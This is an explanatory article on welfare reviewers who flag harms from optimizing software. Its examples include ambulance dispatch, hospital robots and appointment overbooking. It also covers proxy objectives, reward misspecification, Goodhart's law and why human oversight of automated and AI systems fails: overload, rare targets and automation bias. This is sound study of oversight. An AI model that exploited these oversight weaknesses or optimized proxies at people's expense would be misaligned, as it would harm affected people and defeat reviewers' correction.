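# Staff who flag harmful decisions made by optimizing systems

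## What a welfare reviewer does

A welfare reviewer is a staff member whose work includes flagging automated decisions that harm people, whatever their job title. Ambulance services, hospitals, warehouses and online platforms now leave many daily decisions to software, such as whom to send, whom to schedule, what to remove and which worker to discipline. Managers give the software a target, and it can hit that target while harming the people its decisions affect. Some reviewers are dispatchers or nurses, while others moderate content, analyse injury records or approve software releases.

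### A correct decision that does harm

In an invented case, a man with a twisted ankle calls for an ambulance at ten past five in the morning. Two crews are free. Crew A can reach him in six minutes and crew B in eight. Crew A is ten hours into a twelve-hour shift and has had no meal break, because it works the busiest district and the software has given it one call after another. Its driver is struggling to stay awake. Crew B has just come on duty, but the software sends crew A.

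The *objective* is the quantity that a system's designers built it to raise or lower, here the minutes between call and arrival. A *constraint* is a limit that the system must respect whatever the effect on the objective. The only constraint here is that no shift may run past twelve hours, and crew A is still within that limit. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that an organisation uses in place of what it wants. The service wants to reduce harm to patients but measures minutes, which are a decent proxy in a cardiac arrest and a nearly worthless one for an ankle injury. The decision is optimal by the system's objective because six minutes is less than eight and the choice breaks no rule.

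Published definitions can be just as narrow. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with two neighbouring depots on Hong Kong Island, defines a choice of depot as "optimal" if the drive takes no longer than it would have from the other depot. That definition is sensible enough for research on predicting traffic, but it leaves out the crew.

The person who notices the driver's state and tries to do something about it has no settled title. "Human in the loop" is a common but muddled label. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate origins: aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where a person's responses become training data. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the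 label covers both an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. New names keep appearing, such as the "Human-on-the-Bridge" of *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), an expert who prepares the tests for an AI system in advance and does not read every response. Few studies measure the welfare reviewer's role directly. The evidence comes from hospital safety research, human-computer interaction, safety engineering, machine-learning theory and law, and much of it concerns people whose work only overlaps with the role.

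### Wrong outputs, omitted harms and drift

If the software's map had not shown that a bridge was closed, and crew A had actually needed fifteen minutes to arrive, the output would have been wrong by the system's own standard. Better data would have changed it, and anyone who compared predicted and actual arrival times would have found the error.

An *omitted harm* is one that the system's objective leaves out, so the decision that causes it is correct by that objective. Correcting the map would not help crew A's driver, and a more accurate optimiser would pick crew A more reliably. The dispatch appears in the logs as a success. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes failures of this kind, which look so much like ordinary operation that organisations come to treat them as normal.

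Safety engineers have long known that accidents can happen while every part works as intended, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to AI. It warns that neither verification (did we build the system right?) nor validation (did we build the right system?) generally captures how the whole system will behave in real use. One of its examples is a model that American health-care organisations used to select patients for extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for medical need. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias, but they missed it because it came from the proxy.

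*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves, within a model, that optimization can harm quantities left out of the objective. In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The designer gives the machine a proxy that covers only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. If the machine optimizes until it settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an uncounted attribute, such as crew rest, is still above its minimum. The machine could reduce rest a little, use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute, and score higher, so it has not yet settled.

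The two authors note that a low minimum for the omitted attribute need not be a disaster. Another theorem shows that the loss is unlimited, roughly, when gains elsewhere cannot make up for unlimited losses in that attribute and its minimum is low enough. In one of their examples, a content feed has four valued attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), but the proxy includes only the first two. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. A reviewer who looked only at the early months would see an improvement.

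Real dispatch software is a much weaker optimiser than the machine in the theorem, but the model still helps explain what a constraint can do. A rule that every crew must eat by its sixth hour raises the minimum rest a crew gets. It does not give any weight to rest beyond that minimum, so a busy service is likely to run its crews right up to the limit.

*Objective drift* is a growing gap between what a system optimises and what the organisation or the people affected want from it. It can come from a change of weights. For example, if management doubles the penalty for late arrivals but leaves the rules on rest unchanged, the system will sacrifice rest for speed more often. An objective can include all the right things and still weigh them badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) illustrates this with traffic control, where the true goal combines commuting time with gentle acceleration,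 which lowers carbon emissions. The paper distinguishes bad weights from two other defects: using the wrong measure for the right concept, and measuring over too small an area.

A fixed objective can also become unsuitable as circumstances change. If most callers once had chest pain and most now have sprains, response time is no longer a good proxy for what the service wants. People also adapt to the metric. Crews learn to press "arrived" a street early, so recorded times improve while patients wait as long as ever. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists gaming as one of four mechanisms behind the law. Another is that hard optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which proxy and goal used to move together. The amount of damage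 depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case of over-optimisation in which that gap has a heavy tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are uncommon but not vanishingly rare.

An omitted harm can be present from the first day, or drift can create it later. Nobody can show drift without a record of how the system behaved before.

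### Where a reviewer stands

A *flag* is a reviewer's recorded warning about one decision or about the system. An *override* is a human decision that replaces the system's output in one case. *Blocking authority* is the power to stop a decision, a launch or a policy without anyone else's agreement. Which of these a reviewer can use depends a good deal on their place in the process.

A dispatcher who must press a key before crew A moves is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because no decision comes out without the human contribution. The dispatcher sees the particulars of one case, and can radio the crew and hear how the driver sounds. They can override the system by sending crew B instead, or stop that one dispatch by withholding approval. But they may well not see that the same thing has happened forty times this month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates control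 before each decision as the strongest and slowest kind, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

When software dispatches crews on its own and a supervisor watches the board, the supervisor is what Baum and Laux call a switch, someone who can redirect a process that runs without them. The supervisor can see patterns, such as one crew getting no breaks or one district having all the late-night calls. He or she can flag these patterns, override individual decisions caught in time, and halt the system if the employer has granted that power. "In time" means before the decision takes effect, however many minutes that leaves. Someone who reads the dispatch logs every Friday can improve next week's dispatching but can't help a driver who has already been sent out.

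In the remaining position, a reviewer judges new weights or a new policy before launch. The reviewer has no decision to override and no tired driver to hear from, only test results and forecasts. But a reviewer with the authority to block a change can protect everyone it would have affected, which no override can do. The nearest category in Baum and Laux is "anticipatory" involvement, in which a person sets limits in advance and revises them after watching the system run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* places people who set objectives and review totals "over the loop" and notes that they see harm to individuals late.

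How late a welfare reviewer notices harm depends on what someone chose to measure. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated delivery robots in a university hospital by replaying 33,079 recorded transport requests. The robots need people to load them, receive the goods and clean them, and the dispatch rule chose missions to reduce lateness. Where the hospital's own transporters supported the robots, 46% of missions began when no transporter was idle, compared with 18% when the same number of missions was picked at random. Staff time saved, the figure a hospital would probably quote, concealed the problem. When transporters did all the support work, the rule saved 4.7 minutes a day by that measure, but they lost as much of their other work as when they carried everything themselves.

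The two researchers then added a constraint that a robot be sent only when idle workers can serve it. Calls on staff fell from 6.5 to 3.6 a day. Lateness also fell, mostly because fewer robots went out, but the average saving in staff time across all the staffing arrangements shrank from 11.9 minutes a day to 6.5. These figures come from a simulation of one hospital with assumed handling times and should not be applied to other hospitals. Still, a launch reviewer with only the lateness figures could not have found the burden on staff.

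A reviewer can hold the right position in a process and still lack the power to act. A dispatcher whose approval the software requires lacks blocking authority if a manager can send crew A anyway, or if each override counts against the dispatcher's speed target. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, command of one's own faculties, and the motivation to do the job properly.

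### From a flag to a changed objective

Suppose the dispatcher overrides the software and sends crew B to the ankle call. At twenty to six another call comes in from the busy district. The software compares driving times again, finds that crew A is nearest, and sends it. The override changed one decision but not the formula. It may have made the formula look better, since the night's record now has one fewer bad outcome.

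Hospital staff also routinely work around problems without reporting them. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, report on 239 hours spent observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for good nursing. When supplies, information or equipment were missing, nurses in 93% of cases did what they needed to carry on and went no further. One who ran out of clean linen took several sets from another unit, which can move the shortage there. Only 7% of responses drew anyone's attention to the problem, even under a deliberately lenient definition. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 staff at an Ontario hospital, who explained that they didn't report a problem when the patient had come to no harm, when it seemed a one-off, or when it happened so often that it had become part of the job.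 These were problems with supplies and paperwork, so we can infer little about software from the percentages. But it is easy to imagine the same habit among dispatchers, since a successful override brings the same relief as borrowed linen.

A flag changes the objective only if several people act on it, and the process can fail at any step. The dispatcher records the case and the reason. Someone gathers similar flags and finds that crews in the busy district keep missing meals. That finding must reach a person with the power to change the objective, who may work in another department or at the company that sold the software, and that person must agree that rest matters. An engineer then adds a term or a constraint, and some weeks later somebody checks whether crews are eating.

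*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a concern moves from real-time oversight, where people correct single outputs, to systemic oversight, where people can retrain or redesign the system. In its radiology example, a radiologist overrides a faulty report, a safety officer reviews the emerging pattern, a committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and reports to the vendor. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, calls for such a pathway to specify its triggers, the people responsible and their response times.

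Staff can communicate some of their concerns by overriding a system's recommendations. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a design for clinical software that logs whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected each recommendation, and what they did instead. Logging has to take only one or two clicks, because even ten seconds is too long for someone who handles dozens of recommendations an hour. A rejection with no reason attached is weak evidence about welfare. Someone might reject a delivery route because a bridge is closed or because the driver is exhausted, and the log would look the same, but only the driver's exhaustion is a reason to change the system's objective.

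Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the person regularly revises the proxy to fit current conditions, the machine can produce value even under adversarial assumptions. In practice, such revisions may be rare. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. Each tutor was to comment on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before students saw changes based on them, so the assistant was changed only once, in week nine. Tutors complained that they could not tell whether their work had any effect, and that nobody had settled how the assistant ought to behave. The researchers improved the reviewing screen, which made the work less tedious, but after twelve weeks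 one tutor was still asking whether anyone would use the reviews to improve the assistant. The researchers concluded that the missing link between the tutors' comments and the assistant's behaviour was "not an interface problem but an oversight problem", though they had studied only a small group in a low-stakes setting.

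## Why reviewers miss harm

To flag a harmful decision, a reviewer has to come across it and recognise it as harmful. Whether a reviewer comes across it depends mostly on what share of decisions is reviewed, so even reviewers who never make a mistake can miss harmful decisions.

### More flags than anyone can read

Suppose a large dispatch system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 0.5% of them, or 50, harm someone. No team can read them all, so the service buys a tool that flags suspicious ones. The tool catches 80% of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It produces 40 correct flags and about 498 false ones (5% of 9,950), so only 7.4% of the day's 538 flags point to real harm. This share is low mainly because harm is rare. If 5% of decisions were harmful, 46% of the same tool's flags would be correct. Frequent false flags can also cause alert fatigue.

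A reviewer who spends four minutes on each flag, six hours a day, clears 90. Six reviewers clear 540, just enough to cover a day's flags. With only three reviewers, about half the flags are read, and if they are taken in random order, the reviewers reach 20 of the 40 that mark harmful decisions. The tool missed another ten harmful decisions, so 30 of the day's 50 go unseen even though nobody has misjudged anything. After five days, about 1,340 flags are waiting, and a new flag joins a queue that would take the three reviewers five working days to clear.

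A queue stays under control only if work arrives more slowly than the team can do it. Six reviewers have 2,160 minutes a day and the flags need 2,150, which leaves ten minutes to spare. If one snowy morning produces 20 extra flags, or 80 minutes of work, the team needs eight working days to catch up, and a second bad morning in that time adds to the delay. With a seventh reviewer, the team would clear the same extra work in under an hour and a half.

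Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to teams that check the output of AI systems. When work arrives at random, the average wait before anyone starts on an item is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

Here ρ is the load, the share of the team's time that incoming work takes up. The term c measures how much review times vary relative to their average, and m/C is the average time that the team as a whole takes per item. The first factor does the damage. It is 3 at a load of 75%, 19 at 95% and 199 at 99.5%, because the spare capacity in the denominator is vanishing. For the dispatch example, with c set to 1, the formula gives these waits:

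| Reviewers | Flags cleared per day | Load | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 | 199% | grows without limit |
| 6 | 540 | 99.5% | about 2.4 hours |
| 7 | 630 | 85% | about 3 minutes |
| 8 | 720 | 75% | about 1.5 minutes |

These are long-run averages, and a real queue this close to its limit would take months to approach the figure for six reviewers. But a manager who staffs the team to match the average number of flags has in effect chosen the row with the 2.4-hour wait, which is far too long when a reviewer needs to stop an ambulance.

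An overloaded team can also speed up. If three reviewers spend two minutes on each flag instead of four, they clear 540 and the backlog stops growing. Bartolucci and Vivo show that something like this is the rational response. In their model, the chance that an error survives a review of length *r* is p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr), where κ is the reviewer's skill. The chance starts at p₀, falls quickly at first and then levels off at p∞, the share of errors that no amount of reading will reveal. As the queue grows, every minute on one item delays all the others, so the best policy is to open only the riskier items and spend less time on those. Scrutiny therefore drops when the system is producing the most work. This is a mathematical result about an ideal reviewer, not an observation of real ones. The model also sends some missed errors back to the same team as repair work, so the team can see the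 effect of missing them, whereas harm missed by a dispatcher is more likely to appear as sick leave in another department's figures.

A stricter tool may be the better remedy. Suppose the service raises the tool's threshold so that it wrongly flags only 2% of harmless decisions but catches 60% of harmful ones instead of 80%. It then produces 229 flags a day, 30 of them correct. Three reviewers can read all of these, so they see 30 harmful decisions a day, compared with 20 when using the more sensitive tool.

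### How slowly drift appears

Reading flags one by one is a poor way to learn whether the system as a whole is getting worse. For that, a reviewer can ignore the tool and read decisions drawn at random. Suppose the service knows from long records that 0.5% of decisions do harm, and wants to notice if the rate doubles to 1%. The count in any sample bounces around by chance, so the reviewer fixes two conditions in advance. If nothing has changed, the risk of a false alarm should be about 5% (a one-sided test, since only a rise matters). If the rate really has doubled, the chance of noticing, which statisticians call power, should be 80%. The usual approximation for the number of decisions is

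n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

With p₀ = 0.005 and p₁ = 0.01, the reviewer needs a sample of about 1,600 decisions. A sample of that size would contain on average 8 harmful decisions if the rate hasn't changed and 16 if it has doubled, and the reviewer raises the alarm at 13. With counts this small, the true risk of a false alarm is closer to 6%. One reviewer checking 90 decisions a day needs 18 working days to get through the sample. If the rate doubled on the first day, the system will by then have made about 900 more harmful decisions than it would have at the old rate.

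Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A rise from 0.5% to 0.6% means ten more harmful decisions every day, but confirming it takes about 33,000 sampled decisions, which would take one person a year to review with no days off. Detecting a change is also harder for a service that never measured its old rate, because it must estimate both rates from samples. It needs roughly 3,700 decisions from before the change and 3,700 from after it.

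Reviewers need a random sample to measure harm, even though they already read the tool's flags, because the tool finds the kinds of harm its builders trained it to find. Suppose harmful decisions double from 50 a day to 100, and the extra 50 are of a new kind, such as sending out exhausted crews, which the tool cannot distinguish from ordinary dispatches. The tool flags 5% of these, the same rate as for harmless decisions, so the total stays at 538 flags a day. The number of flagged decisions that are harmful rises from 40 to between 42 and 43, which no reviewer would notice. If the queue has a fixed length, such as the 500 riskiest decisions each day, its size cannot show an increase in harm. Flag counts can also rise when harm has not changed, because a lower threshold produces more flags.

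Gaube and colleagues note that some warning signs emerge only in aggregate data, which random sampling can provide. But if one of the six reviewers switches from reading flags to reading randomly sampled decisions, 90 flags a day go unread, and six or seven of those are real. That is a lot to miss for a team that sees its job as stopping individual harms, and I suspect many such teams would refuse to make the switch.

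### Looking for something rare

Reviewers miss some harmful decisions, and they miss a larger share when harmful decisions are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this line of research, in which Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

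Professionals at their ordinary work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the 14 radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible enough to detect.

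As Evans and colleagues admit, the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers. Radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. They did better than in the clinic, although one would expect those conditions to make them less careful. If a reviewer of random dispatch decisions also overlooked 30% of harms, the test for a doubled rate would need about 2,300 decisions over 25 days, instead of 1,600 over 18 days.

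Reviewers might miss rare harms because they become less able to tell a target from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets apart hardly changed. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The shift in threshold is probably overestimated, since smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. More than half of the comparisons that qualified also lacked usable data. Still, if the threshold is what shifts, changing what reviewers expect to find will probably help more than teaching them to look harder at each case.

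The threshold rose more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think that a long run of "correct, nothing there" teaches people to expect nothing. Welfare reviewers seldom get such quick feedback, so laboratory figures may exaggerate their problem, or their problem may even be a different one. In some experiments where people sort items into categories without feedback, they widen a category as its members become rare, including things they would once have left out. Deciding whether a shift pattern is "harmful" is closer to sorting than to spotting a tumour, so reviewers might respond to a safer system by flagging milder and milder cases.

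A simpler explanation is that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 searches each for a letter T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of searches for some people and in 50% for the rest. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. To the researchers' surprise, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity in most of their analyses. Participants did the task at home on their own computers for £12, conditions fairly similar to tedious work but not to work that matters.

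A supervisor who watches a live dispatch board has a harder job than someone who reads logs, because the signs of trouble come and go. Psychologists study this kind of watching as "vigilance". Their experiments mostly use brief signals, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the standard finding that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch goes on longer. Gaube and colleagues include long passive monitoring among the tasks for which people are poorly suited. The finding is long established, but it concerns lights and tones and gives no rate that applies to a dispatch room.

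An obvious failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect without any on-screen warning. They found and fixed 12 of 24 defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are very small. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not make them less so. This is perhaps more worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to report their own doubts.

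### Accepting the system's answer

Most reviewers see the software's decision before they form their own, which invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

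Experience helped, but even experts got most of the misleading cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated and gave bad advice far more often than the tools hospitals would buy.

 

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme as they worked with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports on what appears to be the same study, which used a commercial tool and 60 cases. When the AI had overlooked a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% working alone and 39% working with the tool six weeks later. They also looked at those images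 slightly less with the tool. But when the AI marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of cases with the tool, against 21% without it.

That contrast matters for welfare review because the software marks nothing when it omits a harm. A dispatcher who sees "optimal: crew A" and no warning is like the reader whose AI has overlooked the cancer. Many experiments test only the other kind of error, in which people follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports one such experiment, with rates of automation bias below 10% both at the US Military Academy and among the general public.

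Other recent results are milder than those from mammography. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and changed their first judgement to follow the advice 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Advice can also help on balance. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), reviewers who saw AI advice corrected 184 wrong answers and abandoned 59 right ones. The net gain shrank to 61 answers improved and 40 made worse when the researchers used an independent answer key and kept only the 27 unambiguous images.

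The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. It may also vary by profession. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted those less on average. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

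Reviewers miss more errors when correcting them takes more effort, which employers can reduce. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for carbon emission figures taken from company reports. Some only had to mark a suggestion as wrong. Others also had to supply the right figure, and they corrected fewer errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic trait. The effort finding suggests that dispatchers are likely to approve more decisions if they can approve with one key but must write a paragraph for every override.

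### Planted cases

An organization can measure how much a reviewer misses by planting cases whose answers are already known. Evans and colleagues suggested turning their experiment into a routine hospital audit. They gave each planted mammogram a fictitious name and a plausible history, kept it out of official records, and revealed the test only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. A dispatch service could do the same with old decisions. It would need to include harmless cases as well as harmful ones, because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every planted harm.

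If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted harms, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Even that rough estimate takes 25 days at two planted harms a day. Planted cases also use up reviewing time. Six reviewers with ten spare minutes a day between them cannot take even one each without falling behind, so testing is hardest to fit in on the overloaded teams that most need it.

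*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that airports already use to project a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. The software tells screeners at once when they spot the fake, and those whose monthly results fall too low get more training. The researchers tested whether planting fake targets also improves detection. In one of their experiments, 32 students searched for rare letters, and planted targets raised the share they found from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at items that resembled the planted targets, but did not inspect more of the display.

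But in another of their experiments, when people searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one, detection of the other did not improve at all. A service that plants late arrivals will probably get reviewers who are good at spotting late arrivals. It cannot plant examples of a harm nobody has thought of, and practice on known harms may draw reviewers' attention away from it.

Evidence on whether planting helps is mixed in other respects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and false alarms rose as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*,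 Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 290 people who sorted images of blood cells on a commercial platform. One image in five showed a cancerous cell. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of them elsewhere but raised more false alarms. A service can therefore use planted cases to make reviewers more cautious, but a test that does this no longer measures how they normally behave.

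The usual alternative is to add a second or third reviewer, but deciding by majority vote can cause more harms to be missed. If each of three reviewers independently catches a harm with probability *p*, a majority vote catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This raises a 70% catch rate to 78% but lowers a 40% rate to 35%. Epping and colleagues found this effect in data from students who looked for cells that appeared in only 10% of images. The students missed 51% of the cells on average, and majority votes missed more. Acting on any single flag would raise the 40% rate to 78%, but it would also mean acting on every reviewer's false alarms. Both calculations assume that the reviewers err independently, which is optimistic when harms are so rare that none of the reviewers expects one.

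Planted cases also need an answer key that people accept. A biopsy can provide one for a tumour, but somebody has to decide how much fatigue in a crew counts as harm. An organisation that left rest out of its objective may well leave it out of the answer key too.

Many organisations will prefer to track the override rate because it costs nothing to collect. But if two reviewers each read 90 flags, seven of them real, and one overrides the seven harmful decisions while the other overrides seven sound ones, both have an override rate of 8%. A low rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* changed their minds in 12% of assessments, and more than half of those changes were for the worse, which the 12% figure doesn't show.

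*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision for each case. If the correct answer is known, an auditor can then count good and bad changes separately. But the reviewer must judge each case before seeing what the software chose, which takes longer than checking its answer. If each flag takes five minutes instead of four, six reviewers clear 432 a day and leave more than a hundred unread.

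## Hospital appointment overbooking

Patients around the world miss about 23% of outpatient appointments without warning, according to *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, a review of trials by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues. Staff and rooms cost a clinic the same whether or not the patient comes, so some clinics book two patients for one slot, and they can now use software to choose which patients to double-book.

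*Predictive overbooking* takes two steps. First, a statistical model estimates each patient's chance of missing the visit. In surveying the field, *Prediction without intervention* notes that the usual predictors are earlier missed visits and a long gap between booking and appointment. Distance, age and type of insurance also appear often. A scheduling program then uses these estimates to assign patients to slots. As Samorani explains in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, the program minimizes a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time, the clinician's idle time and the clinician's overtime.

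### Why the same patients wait

Suppose a clinic has three patients to fit into the last two slots of the morning, so it double-books the final slot. Ann misses 10% of her visits, while Ben and Carla each miss 40%. If Ben and Carla share the final slot, both turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and one of them has to wait. When Ben comes, there is a 60% chance that Carla comes too, so if each is equally likely to go first, his chance of waiting is 30%. Ann has the earlier slot to herself and no chance of waiting.

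The program could have put Ann in the shared slot instead:

| Who shares the last slot | Chance that someone waits and the clinic runs over | Slots expected to stand empty |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carla | 36% | 0.26 |
| Ann and Ben | 54% | 0.44 |

Pairing Ben with Carla gives less waiting, overtime and idle time, so changing the weights would not change the program's choice. Over a full day, efficient schedules also tend to put a patient who is likely to miss the appointment in the slot after a double-booked one, because any overrun extends into that slot.

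Of the three faults, this is an omitted harm. The objective includes waiting, but the program adds up everyone's minutes without considering who waits. This matters more because missed visits are not random. In the United States, Black patients miss more appointments on average, for reasons that include low income, so even a program with perfectly accurate predictions would give them more of the shared slots. A long wait may also discourage a patient from coming to the next visit, which would raise their predicted risk and make another double-booking more likely.

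### The objection at UC San Francisco

In January 2020, three physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina, described in *Health Affairs* how they had examined a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments, before their clinics used it. The model came with the hospital's record system, made by Epic, whose software held the records of over 45% of Americans by 2022. According to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the model used personal information (including ethnicity, financial class and body mass index), clinical history, past use of health care, and appointment details such as time and weekday.

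The physicians objected that overbooking based on these scores could systematically take care away from already marginalised people. They first rebuilt the model without any personal characteristics, but decided this would not solve the problem. A patient who cannot get time off work misses visits, and those missed visits remain in the record after the patient's financial class is deleted. A patient whose obesity limits their mobility might still arrive on time and find the slot double-booked.

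Later research supports their worry about attendance history. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, a 2026 study of joint-replacement clinics, found that the odds of a missed visit rose by about 26% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of appointments a patient had missed at other clinics. Patients who received reminders through the online portal missed fewer visits. But people without reliable internet at home are less likely to use a portal, so including portal use in a model could count against them. Removing every input connected with disadvantage would leave a developer very little to predict with.

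The UCSF team kept the prediction but revised the model to trigger only "patient-positive" measures, which help the patient to attend. After it went live in 12 clinics, their no-show rates fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. This is weak evidence that the model caused the fall, since attendance varies from year to year for many reasons. Oikonomidi and colleagues excluded studies from their review if they had no comparison group over the same period.

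### What it costs to close the gap

A few months before the UCSF account appeared, a group of outside researchers had reached a similar conclusion by calculation. The Black Women's Health Imperative (BWHI 2019), an advocacy organisation whose president was one of the researchers, announced their work as the first to measure racial disparities in appointment scheduling. The journal version, *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues 2022), compared average waiting times after applying different scheduling methods to simulated data and to data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients missed more visits than others. Black patients could wait 30% longer than others, according to *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (INFORMS 2021), a press release from the society that publishes the journal.

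The researchers tried four ways to reduce the gap. The last column of the table shows the loss in schedule quality, measured by the usual sum of waiting, idle time and overtime.

| Change to the software | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss in schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same average risk | none | 14% |
| Predict without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals likely to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
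| Minimise waiting for the racial group likely to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

The method in the second row, which resembles the UCSF team's first attempt, failed because, as that team explained, a patient's history of missed visits still correlates with race. The method in the last row, which the researchers call "race-aware", leaves the predictions unchanged. It replaces everyone's waiting time in the objective with the waiting time of the group that would otherwise wait longer.

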